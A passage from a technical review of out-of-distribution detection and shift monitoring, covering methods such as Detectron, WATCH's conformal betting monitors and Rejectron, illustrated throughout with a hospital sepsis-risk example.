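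Lee and colleagues show that the groups often remain separable, but along a direction that changes with the conditions. Their method keeps a running average of each group's features and scores an input by its relative distance to the two averages. Its AUROC was at least 9 percentage points higher than earlier methods' on distorted ImageNet images and 5 points higher on clean ones. However, it needs a stream of inputs rather than a single one, and half of the images in each main test batch were foreign, which makes detection much easier than finding 100 foreign inputs among 100,000.

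### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony and colleagues found that small foreign marks on an image can be harder to detect the less they resemble the training data, the opposite of what one would expect. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

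The researchers used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, pills and metal nuts. They labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign mark, and measured how close each mark's average colour was to that of the region of interest, the part of the image that matters for the classifier's task. For skin images, this region is the lesion, so red ink counts as similar and green, purple or black ink as dissimilar. They tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, with three network architectures and 25 random seeds.

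Most methods detected similar marks better. On skin images, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink than for black. Averaged over real ink marks and colour charts, the AUROC of methods based on features dropped by 7.1 percentage points when the marks were dissimilar, against 1.5 points for methods based mainly on confidence. Only one of the 40 methods, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct images, had no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. For ink on pills and metal nuts, the AUROCs were:

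| Score | Pills, similar ink | Pills, dissimilar ink | Nuts, similar ink | Nuts, dissimilar ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 78% | 78% | 59% | 45% |
| Mahalanobis | 72% | 69% | 70% | 58% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93% | 86% | 71% | 37% |

These figures come from only 18 images of pills and 16 of nuts with ink, so the exact values are not very reliable. The skin results come from thousands of images.

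Images with red marks might differ from the others in some other way. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in the skin images, turning those similar in colour to the lesions black and giving the dissimilar ones the average colour of a lesion. Most methods still did better on charts with colours similar to the lesions. The X-ray experiment is even more convincing because it changed the features the classifiers had learned to use. The classifiers diagnosed an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray, and the foreign marks were small squares. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell by 6.3 per cent as the squares went from bright to dark. When the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, the trend reversed, and the AUROC fell by 4.3 per cent as the squares went from dark to bright.

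The researchers' explanation is that changing an image's colour tends to move its features in directions that already vary a lot among ordinary images. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to those directions, so even a large change adds little distance. The researchers used the colour charts to find the five most colour-sensitive directions and removed them from the features, which narrowed the gap for several methods on ink marks too. Varying the colours of the training images had inconsistent effects, and the strong version reduced classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

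Ignoring the dissimilar marks would be unsafe, because the skin classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 on images with black. The study covers only colour and brightness, and it leaves out charts that fill at least a tenth of the image, since detectors found these easily in any colour. It also reports each method's best configuration, which a developer could not identify without examples of the foreign marks.

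### Features that leave out the difference

A more basic objection is that a classifier learns only what helps to separate its own classes. A network trained to tell cars from trucks, for example, need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If two inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, so any score computed from the features or logits is the same for both. The hospital's network might give a 75-year-old the same features as a 55-year-old with slightly worse blood values. No threshold on such a score could then separate the two patients, although a check on age would.

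*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* develops this objection with experiments. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats largely the same features, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 54 per cent. Logits also have the problem that they measure uncertainty about which class is right, not whether any class is. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are ordinary inputs but produce high uncertainty of this kind, and logit scores separated them from new-class images with an AUROC of only about 60 per cent. Conversely, classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary images.

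The paper estimates how much information the features lack by training a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images, which a real detector could not do. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on one difficult dataset. The paper calls that shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong because a nonlinear detector might do better with the same features. The result also suggests that a large network's features contain most of the information needed. Real detectors did considerably worse because they could not identify which features to use. Limiting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

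The paper also rejects ensembles and Bayesian methods, which flag inputs on which many plausible models disagree. It argues that as training data accumulate, the models converge and stop disagreeing, even on foreign inputs. More training data did make detection worse in the paper's experiment, but that experiment used a linear layer on fixed features. A Gaussian process with a suitably rough kernel would remain uncertain about 75-year-olds however many younger patients it trained on, so the argument is weaker for models whose predictions can vary in many ways outside the training support.

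Defenders can argue that richer features help, and the paper itself accepts that pretraining on many classes generally does. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that features of a whole image smooth out small but telling details. They use a model trained on images and text to divide an object into parts, then score both how each part looks and how the parts fit together. The second score is meant to catch cases such as a cup that resembles a basket part by part but has its handle in the wrong place. Like the values of the 30-year-old with kidney failure, the cup's parts are unusual only in combination. They report that their method cut the false-positive rate by about 55 per cent on a benchmark of fine-grained differences.

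### What ordinary data can teach a detector

Even a detector that uses the raw inputs has to learn from ordinary data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when an algorithm can approach the best detector in a given class as it gets more ordinary data, whatever the foreign inputs are. (This is a different Fang from the one cited for the four squares.) Their answer has the same form as the proof with two opposite rules. The training data don't depend on which foreign inputs will arrive, so a single detector must be close to the best against all of them.

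Suppose a detector can use only one age cut-off, accepting either everyone below it or everyone above it. The best detector accepts everyone below 60 if the foreign patients are over 60, and everyone above 20 if they are children. The hospital can't tell which one it needs from records of patients aged 20 to 60. A detector with two cut-offs would work in both cases, so the limit here comes from the class of detectors.

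More flexible detectors don't help if ordinary and foreign inputs can look alike. Suppose they look identical. If 10 per cent of inputs are foreign, accepting every input gives an error of 10 per cent. If 90 per cent are foreign, the detector has to reject every input to get the same error. The better choice therefore depends on the share of foreign inputs, which can't be estimated from ordinary data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm succeeds for every possible pair of ordinary and foreign distributions. For fully connected networks, they show that success can remain impossible even if the two distributions' supports don't overlap, unless the number of possible inputs is finite.

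Their positive results need further assumptions. A nearest-neighbour detector can succeed if the input space is closed and bounded and every foreign input is at least some fixed distance from the ordinary support. This distance serves as the scale that developers had to choose when estimating the support. The sepsis example doesn't meet the distance condition, because the foreign ages start exactly where the training ages end. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again prove impossibility theorems whose conditions may not hold in practice.

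In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider such negative results highly pessimistic, because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for all problems in a family, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size may vary with the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This improves the theory but helps a developer less, because she doesn't know which problem she has and so cannot tell whether her sample is large enough.

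### Scoring the chance of an error

Developers often care more about whether a prediction is wrong than about whether the input is foreign. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives a score for detecting wrong predictions. Let $p_c$ be the density of inputs that the model classifies correctly and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, or any score that ranks inputs in the same order. Among all rules that reject a given share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

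If the model's confidence always equals its chance of being right, maximum softmax ranks inputs in this order. Doubt about the class is then exactly what a developer should measure, so the earlier objection to logits doesn't apply to this use. For models with less reliable confidence, Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from features. One version compares two nearest-neighbour distances,

$$s(x) = \ln \frac{v_k(x)}{u_k(x)},$$

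where $u_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th closest training input that the model classified correctly, and $v_k$ the distance to the $k$-th closest that it got wrong.

They tested the scores on ImageNet and six shifted variants, including sketches and distorted photographs. The metric is the model's error rate on the inputs it accepts, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. For a model trained on images and text, the results were:

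| Score | Average error on accepted inputs |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 9.8% |
| Maximum softmax | 8.4% |
| Ratio of the two distances | 5.9% |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 5.7% |
| Ratio and gap combined | 5.0% |

Separating correct from wrong training examples clearly improves the distance score, but most of the improvement over maximum softmax probability comes from the gap between the two highest logits, which is trivial to compute.

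The lemma assumes that $p_c$ and $p_w$ are both positive on the same support, which excludes the patients over 60. Far from all training data, the two distances become nearly equal. If they are 100 and 104, the score is 0.04, and it approaches zero as the input moves further away. A score near zero can also come from a patient similar to those in the training data, if the model is right about such patients only about half the time. The hospital would therefore also have to check the distance.

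Language models that classify text have similar problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 96 per cent accuracy on its own test data. At 95 per cent acceptance, uncertainty scores accepted over 95 per cent of examples from a second dataset for the same task and over 92 per cent from a dataset of questions and answers. Many of the predictions on the second dataset for the same task may still be correct, because the labels are the same. On shifted Amazon reviews, Heng and Soh's best combination reduced the average error only from 13.9 to 13.6 per cent. These tests all use models with a fixed list of labels. A chatbot's answer can take countless forms, so its confidence in the next word doesn't directly give a score for the whole prompt. Heng and Soh leave generative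 models to future work.

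## Monitoring a stream of inputs for shifts too large to correct

Scoring inputs one at a time misses many foreign ones, but a group of inputs can reveal a change that no single input does. In the sepsis example, half of the training patients were under 40. If the next ten patients are all between 40 and 60, none of them is unusual on their own. But if ages still followed the training distribution, ten patients in a row would all be 40 or older only about once in 1,000 times.

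Counting flagged inputs can also make a weak detector useful. The earlier detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary inputs and half of the foreign ones. Out of 1,000 ordinary inputs, it flags 50, give or take 7. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs are foreign, it flags about 95, which is far too many to be due to chance. The hospital then knows that something has changed, though not which 50 or so of the flagged inputs are foreign. Counting doesn't help when foreign inputs are very rare. In the earlier example with 100 foreign inputs among 100,000, they add only about 45 flagged inputs, and chance alone moves the total by about 70.

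### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares two samples and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. The test flags a shift when the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5 per cent.

For a single feature such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative shares. Half of the training patients are 40 or younger but none of the deployed patients are, so the gap at age 40 is 0.5. With many features, analysts can test each one separately and divide the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent.

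Statistical tests that compare deployment inputs with training inputs work poorly on raw images because images have too many pixels, so researchers usually reduce each image to a few numbers first. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to do this. One uses the deployed classifier's softmax probabilities and tests each class's probability separately. Another trains a domain classifier on half of the data to tell deployment inputs from training inputs, then checks whether it does better than chance on the other half.

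They applied ten kinds of shift to MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotations and the removal of one class. With the level set at 5 per cent, the tests detected these shares of the shifts:

| Test applied to | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

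The domain classifier did badly on small samples, which gave it few new images to learn from. Shifts that affected few images were also hard to detect. With 1,000 images, the softmax test detected 84 per cent of shifts that altered every image but only 54 per cent of those that altered a tenth of the images. It also misses any shift that leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, though Rabanser and colleagues expect this to matter rarely.

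### Why a detected shift may not be a gap in the training data

Suppose the hospital's new patients are all aged 20 to 40 instead of 40 to 80, so that all of them are inside the training support. The largest gap between the cumulative shares is still 0.5, and the best possible domain classifier is still 75 per cent accurate. A two-sample test therefore gives equally strong evidence of a shift whether half of the new patients lie outside the training support or none do.

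With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to matter. In the experiments, the softmax test detected the removal of a class 70 per cent of the time with 10,000 images, although removing a class, such as the digit 0, from the deployment data creates no new kind of input. The tests also found a shift between MNIST's training and test images, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, and a direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$.

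Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. COIL-100 is a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. Rabanser and colleagues used the photographs taken at angles from 0 to 175 degrees as training data and those taken from 180 to 355 degrees as deployment data. The tests detected the shift easily, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

To find out whether a shift does harm, they suggest labeling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as coming from deployment, then checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. At the hospital, the patients selected this way would be over 60, so anyone reading the list would also notice the gap.

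### Detectron and disagreement among classifiers

A test can also take the model into account. The decision tree, the Gaussian process and the neural network all fitted the hospital's records reasonably well but gave a 75-year-old very different risks. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, base a test on this kind of disagreement. They call a covariate shift harmful if several models do well on the training distribution but disagree more often on deployment inputs. Their method, Detectron, looks for such models within one model class:

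1. Take the deployed classifier and a small batch of $m$ new inputs without labels.
2. Train a second classifier of the same type on the original training data, and also reward it for contradicting the first on the new inputs. A correct training label earns 1 point and a contradiction earns $1/(m+1)$, so all the contradictions together are worth less than one training label.
3. Set aside the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the first on the rest. Stop after at most five classifiers and record the share of inputs that any of them contradicted.
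4. Repeat the procedure 100 times on batches of held-back training inputs. Report a shift if the share for the new batch is higher than for 95 per cent of these batches.

A variant uses the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of the share of contradictions. The researchers tested it on three shifts that reduce accuracy. The first is CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, on which their classifier's accuracy fell from 87 to 77 per cent. The second is Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and the third uses heart-disease records from different countries. The table gives the chance of detecting each shift with 10 and with 50 new inputs.

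| Shift | Detectron (entropy) | Softmax test | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 35%, 92% | 7%, 12% | 3%, 4% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 97%, 100% | 16%, 87% | 11%, 59% |
| Heart patients in other countries | 45%, 100% | 13%, 46% | 15%, 98% |

Detectron's advantage is largest with small batches, but it requires training many classifiers, and training must stop early enough. If it runs too long, a large network can memorise contradictions for any batch, even one of ordinary inputs. The share of contradictions is then 100 per cent for every batch, so the test can't detect a shift.

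A positive result from Detectron is closer to evidence of missing support than a positive two-sample test is, because one classifier can contradict another on inputs without training labels and not increase its error on the training data. But it doesn't establish that support is missing, because contradictions presumably also add little training error where training examples are sparse or ambiguous. The photographs in CIFAR-10.1 look very similar to those in CIFAR-10, and nobody has identified a region that the training data lacks.

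Detectron can also raise no alarm about inputs outside the training support, and Ginsberg and colleagues intend this, since an alarm would only waste time if the model is still accurate on such inputs. They trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, and it was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of digit images with blacked-out corners, which a simple network classified with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, probably because the digits are in the centre.

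Detectron may miss a harmful shift if the hospital's model class is too simple. Suppose the model is a logistic regression on age. The patients under 60 largely determine its two coefficients, so a second logistic regression that fits them equally well will also agree with the first at age 75. Detectron would then find no shift, even if the true risk rises sharply after 65. Ginsberg and colleagues accept this limitation but expect it to be rare in practice, because a model that is too simple often does poorly on its own training distribution and so isn't deployed. This is less reassuring when the relation between age and risk is simple up to age 60 and changes afterwards, because the model could then do well on its training distribution.

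### A bet against no change

Each of these tests examines a single batch. A hospital that runs a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate every week has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its patient population never changes. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the model. WATCH, a monitoring method from Prinster and colleagues, builds on these martingales.

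The starting point is conformal prediction, which compares a model's error on a new case with its errors on calibration data. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will spend in intensive care, and the hospital has held back 99 patients whose stays it knows. Each patient's score $v_i$ is the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual stay. Once a new patient's stay is known, her conformal p-value is

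$$p = \frac{\#\{i : v_i > v_{n+1}\} + u\, \#\{i : v_i = v_{n+1}\}}{n+1},$$

where $i$ runs over the $n$ calibration patients and the new one, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If exactly four calibration patients have larger errors, $p$ is $(4 + u)/100$, or between 0.04 and 0.05. If she comes from the same distribution as the calibration patients, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

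The same p-value gives a prediction interval before her stay is known. The interval contains every length of stay for which $p$ would exceed a chosen level $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, the interval extends above and below the prediction by the 90th smallest calibration error, and it contains the true stay at least 90 per cent of the time.

To monitor a stream, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. Each bet multiplies her wealth by

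$$h(p) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \varepsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = -1$ she gains when $p$ is below 0.5, with $\varepsilon = 1$ she gains when it is above, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ she doesn't bet. If the p-values are uniform, $h(p)$ averages 1 whatever she chooses, so the game is fair. After $t$ patients her wealth is

$$M_t = h(p_1) \times h(p_2) \times \dots \times h(p_t).$$

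If the model's errors grow after a shift, most p-values are small. If every p-value is 0.05 and the gambler always sets $\varepsilon = -1$, her wealth grows by a factor of 1.45 per patient, reaching about 86 after 12 patients and 125 after 13.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $c$ times its starting value. In a fair game, the probability that this ever happens is at most $1/c$, a result called Ville's inequality. With $c = 100$, the hospital therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long it runs the monitor. In the example above, the alarm comes with the 13th patient.

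A real gambler doesn't know in advance which way the p-values will move. WATCH therefore spreads the money over the three values of $\varepsilon$ and moves more of it to the values that have been winning. It keeps part of the money evenly spread, so the wealth never falls below 0.2. Otherwise, the monitor could lose nearly everything during a long quiet period and then take much longer to reach $c$.

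### Adding weights and a second monitor

This basic monitor reacts to any change in the errors, even an improvement. If the hospital starts admitting younger patients with more predictable stays, the errors shrink and the p-values become too large. A gambler who sets $\varepsilon = 1$ then wins, and the monitor raises an alarm although the model's predictions have improved.

To avoid such alarms, WATCH gives each patient a weight proportional to the density ratio:

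$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \tilde w_i \Big[ \mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_{n+1}\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_{n+1}\} \Big], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \tilde w_i = 1.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the weighted p-value equals the earlier one. When the new patients are aged 40 to 60, calibration patients under 40 get no weight, so the monitor compares each new error only with errors on patients of similar age. The weighted p-values are uniform if the relation between input and label is unchanged and the density ratio is correct. The gambler now bets against those two assumptions, so a mild covariate shift with a well-estimated ratio gives her no advantage. The prediction intervals use the same weights.

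A second monitor looks at the inputs alone. Its score is the distance from a patient's record to its nearest neighbour, so it needs no labels. The main monitor runs without weights until the input monitor's wealth passes a threshold. WATCH then estimates density ratios with a domain classifier and updates them as more patients arrive. The two monitors together give a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
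|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | no shift |
| alarm | quiet | mild covariate shift, which the weights have corrected |
| quiet | alarm | concept shift |
| alarm | alarm | extreme covariate shift |

The false-alarm guarantee requires independent p-values. Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that the p-values were independent for any data distribution, but the current version of their paper gives a counterexample with three observations, in which a gambler can gain 8.3 per cent on average from a bet that should be fair. The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows each observation to depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Under the covariate-shift assumption, all observations are independent, so the condition holds and the correction does not affect the experiments.

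The version that the researchers run has another gap, because WATCH stops adding patients to the calibration data once the weighting starts. All later p-values therefore depend on the same calibration patients. If the model happened to make unusually small errors on them, every later p-value tends to be slightly too small, and the wealth can grow without any shift. According to the appendix, the theorem then directly covers only the first weighted p-value. The researchers extend the guarantee by assuming that the calibration errors match their true distribution exactly, which is approximately right for a large calibration set. With the hospital's 99 calibration patients, the 1 per cent is a rough figure.

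### How WATCH performed

The test of mild shifts used records of about 33,000 people from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. After 500 test cases, the researchers changed the mix towards younger and better-educated people. The unweighted monitor raised an alarm, although its prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before. The weighted monitor raised no alarm, and its intervals became narrower while still containing the true value about 90 per cent of the time. These results are averages over 200 runs.

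For more severe shifts, they brightened CIFAR-10 images to different degrees and mixed them with clean ones:

| Brightness corruption | Share of clean images | Weighted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | no alarm |
| Level 1 | over 50% | no alarm |
| Level 3 | 40% | wealth rises, but no alarm |
| Level 5 | 30% | alarm |

The unweighted monitor had already raised an alarm at level 1. Across all types of corruption, the weighted monitor raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the unweighted one. At level 5 it also reacted faster, after an average of 130 images instead of 170, but at level 1 it was slightly slower.

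The paper's main comparison of detection delays concerns concept shift. It uses three datasets whose labels were changed as a function of some of the inputs, and measures delay as the number of observations before an alarm. The competing method, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, directly tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the true value.

| Dataset | Weighted monitor | Unweighted monitor | Tracking missed intervals |
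|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Both betting monitors were at least three times as fast as the competing method here, and the weights made almost no difference. This is evidence that betting detects changed labels quickly, but not that WATCH quickly detects inputs from outside the training support.

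Prinster and colleagues also tested the diagnosis on the medical-expenditure data, using a mild covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift. On average over 200 runs, the two monitors gave the right pattern in all three cases. Each case had only one kind of shift.

### Other causes of a double alarm

The main monitor needs labels because its score compares each prediction with the true outcome. A delay of 116 observations therefore means 116 patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. For a stay in intensive care, the outcome may not be known for weeks, and for some predictions it is never known. Until outcomes are known, the hospital has only the input monitor, which cannot distinguish a mild shift from an extreme one.

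The researchers also called shifts "extreme" without measuring a gap in support. In the brightness test, the level of corruption and the share of corrupted images rose together, so it isn't clear which of the two caused the alarm. The researchers had also mixed corrupted images into the data for the weighted monitor to improve its weights, so such images were not entirely new to it. For a graded test on synthetic data, they sampled inputs from the original distribution with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda |x - 18|}$. A larger $\lambda$ makes extreme values of $x$ more common, but every sampled value is still inside the original support. This test therefore shows how WATCH responds to a very uneven density ratio, not to inputs outside the support.

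A poor estimate of the density ratio can produce the same pattern. In another synthetic example, a straight boundary could not separate the new inputs from the old ones. With logistic regression as the classifier, the weights were wrong and the main monitor raised an alarm. With a neural network on the same data, the weights were accurate enough to correct the shift, and the monitor raised no alarm. A double alarm may therefore only mean that the hospital should try a more flexible estimator.

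Two mild changes at once can also look like an extreme one. Suppose half of the new patients are in their forties, as in the earlier mild shift, and a new microbe triples the risk of sepsis at age 45. The change in ages triggers the input monitor. The weights correct for the ages but not for the microbe, so the main monitor also raises an alarm. The rule then classifies this as an extreme covariate shift, even though every patient is inside the training support and the problem is a concept shift. This combination is plausible because an outbreak often changes both who comes to hospital and how ill they are.

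For patients over 60, even labels cannot show whether the risk has changed, because the hospital has no earlier records to compare them with.

### When nearly all the weight falls on the new patient

Extreme covariate shift could also make the main monitor go quiet. This follows from the weighted p-value, though the paper doesn't present it as a derivation. Suppose that no calibration patient has the same error as the new patient. The formula then becomes

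$$p = \tilde w_{n+1}\, u + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, \mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_{n+1}\}.$$

The sum on the right cannot exceed $1 - \tilde w_{n+1}$. If the new patient has 99 per cent of the weight, $p$ lies between $0.99u$ and $0.99u + 0.01$. So $p$ is almost equal to the random number $u$, and therefore almost uniform, whether the model's prediction was perfect or wrong by a month. The gambler gains almost nothing from such p-values, so any alarm would be due to chance.

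The prediction interval is useless in the same situation. Intervals normally use $u = 1$, which makes them slightly wider than necessary and gives every possible length of stay a p-value of at least $\tilde w_{n+1}$. Once this weight exceeds $\alpha$, the interval is unbounded and includes every possible stay. A hospital that checked only how often its intervals contained the true stay would therefore find no errors.

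WATCH makes an exception for this case. When the new patient's weight reaches $\alpha$, it sets $u$ to 0 when computing the p-value, which Prinster and colleagues describe as a penalty for uninformative intervals. The p-value is then at most $1 - \tilde w_{n+1}$, or 0.01 in the example. A gambler who always bets on small p-values multiplies her wealth by at least 1.49 per patient and passes 100 by the 12th. So the derivation holds for the plain formula, but WATCH as implemented raises an alarm.

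The exception deliberately makes the p-values non-uniform, so the $1/c$ limit on false alarms no longer applies. If each new patient's weight is 10 per cent, a gambler who bets on small p-values gains 5 per cent per patient on average, even when the density ratio is correct and the relation between input and label is unchanged. The alarm is still useful, because when almost all the weight falls on new patients, the calibration data contain hardly anyone comparable. This is the closest WATCH comes to detecting missing support.

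Whether the exception applies to a 75-year-old depends on the estimator and the size of the calibration set. The logistic regression used earlier to estimate the density ratio gives a weight of about 4 at age 60 and about 37 at age 75. With 100 calibration patients, the 75-year-old would have about a third of the total weight, so the exception would apply at $\alpha$ = 10 per cent. With 1,000, she would have only about 5 per cent, so it would not apply. A flexible network that separates the age groups sharply could give her nearly all the weight in both cases.

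When the exception doesn't apply, the monitor compares the model's error on her mostly with its errors on patients in their late fifties. It raises an alarm if the model does clearly worse on the older patients than on those in their fifties. If it has raised no alarm after several hundred older patients, this is real evidence that the model's errors have not grown much, because the monitor uses those patients' actual outcomes. By then, the hospital also has labelled records of patients over 60, which it lacked when it trained the model.

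## Abstaining with a guarantee

WATCH's main monitor can raise an alarm only after the model has made predictions for some new patients and the hospital knows their outcomes. A model that may abstain can avoid some of the errors in those predictions. The detectors for single inputs let a model abstain, but they don't guarantee a limit on how often it is wrong about the inputs they accept. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves such a limit for any deployment inputs, even if an adversary chooses them. The learner must be allowed to abstain and needs a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs.

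A model that rejects every input makes no errors, so a useful guarantee must also limit rejections. It cannot simply cap the share of deployed patients that the model rejects, because rejecting everyone over 60 may be the right decision. Goldwasser and colleagues instead limit how often the model rejects patients from the training distribution. Let $h$ be the classifier, $f$ the true rule and $S$ the set of inputs that the model accepts. The two quantities are

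$$\text{rej}_{tr} = P_{tr}(x \notin S), \qquad \text{err}_{de} = P_{de}\big(x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)\big).$$

PQ learning, named after the two input distributions, $P$ and $Q$, requires $\text{rej}_{tr} + \text{err}_{de}$ to be at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This must hold for every $P$ and $Q$, given enough records. The learner may assume only that the same rule $f$ applies in training and deployment and that $f$ belongs to a known class.

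### An interval on a line

Suppose a condition affects every patient in one unknown age interval and no one outside it. A hospital has labelled records of 10,000 patients aged 20 to 60, and unlabelled records of 1,000 new patients aged 40 to 80.

If the training patients with the condition are those aged 45 to 50, each end of the interval lies in a gap of about a day and a half in age between a patient with the condition and the nearest one without it. The learner rejects new patients in these two gaps and makes no errors. It even correctly predicts that 75-year-olds are healthy, because the class contains no rule with a second interval. If every training patient over 45 has the condition, the interval could end anywhere past 60, so the learner rejects everyone older than its oldest training patient.

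The hardest case is when no training patient has the condition. The interval could then be in any gap between neighbouring training ages, so no new patient's label is certain, and rejecting every uncertain patient would mean rejecting everyone, even without a shift. But the interval must lie within a single gap, since otherwise it would contain a training patient. The learner can therefore reject all new patients in any gap that holds more than $k$ of them, predict "healthy" elsewhere, and make at most $k$ errors. With $k = 5$, it rejects the 500 or so patients over 60, who all fall into the gap above the oldest training patient. It almost certainly rejects nobody else, because the gaps between training patients aged 40 to 60 hold 0.1 new patients on average.

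This strategy needs the unlabelled batch to find gaps in the training data that many of the new inputs fall into. If the next 1,000 patients were all born within the same hour, one wrong guess about that hour would make every prediction wrong, even though each patient would look ordinary on their own.

### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does this for other classes of rules too. It takes $n$ labelled training inputs and $n$ unlabelled deployment inputs:

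1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled inputs.
2. Search the class for a rival $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many still-accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which $h$ and $c$ differ, and return to step 2.

Ordinary training software can do the search. The developer lists each training input $n + 1$ times with $h$'s label and each accepted deployment input once with the opposite label, then looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on this list. As in Detectron, disagreeing with $h$ on one training input adds more errors than disagreeing on the whole deployment batch removes.

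The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule $f$ agrees with $h$ on all training inputs, so it is a possible rival. If $h$ were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training input, because every rival agrees with $h$ on all of them. The rejected region is fairly simple because it is defined by few rivals from a simple class, so it is unlikely to miss all $n$ training inputs while containing much of the training distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its share of that distribution is at most of order $d/(n\varepsilon)$. $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label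 in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer errors but more rejections. Setting the two limits equal gives $\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{d/n}$. With 10,000 training records and a fixed batch of the same size, the exact formula for intervals limits errors and rejections of training-like patients to 7.6 per cent each, with 95 per cent probability. For a linear classifier with 100 features, $d$ is 101 and both limits rise to 54 per cent, which is nearly useless.

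Without a shift, ordinary learning achieves a much lower error, of order $d/n$. The difference is partly unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$, however many unlabelled inputs it has. Their proof uses the following construction. Suppose training patients come in 80,000 equally common kinds, deployed patients come from only 400 of these, and exactly two of the 400 kinds are ill while the rest are healthy. A sample of 10,000 training records includes about 47 of the 400 kinds. If the learner rejects the other 353, it rejects 0.44 per cent of training-like patients. If it calls them all healthy, it misdiagnoses 0.44 per cent of deployed patients on average, and calling them all ill would be far worse.

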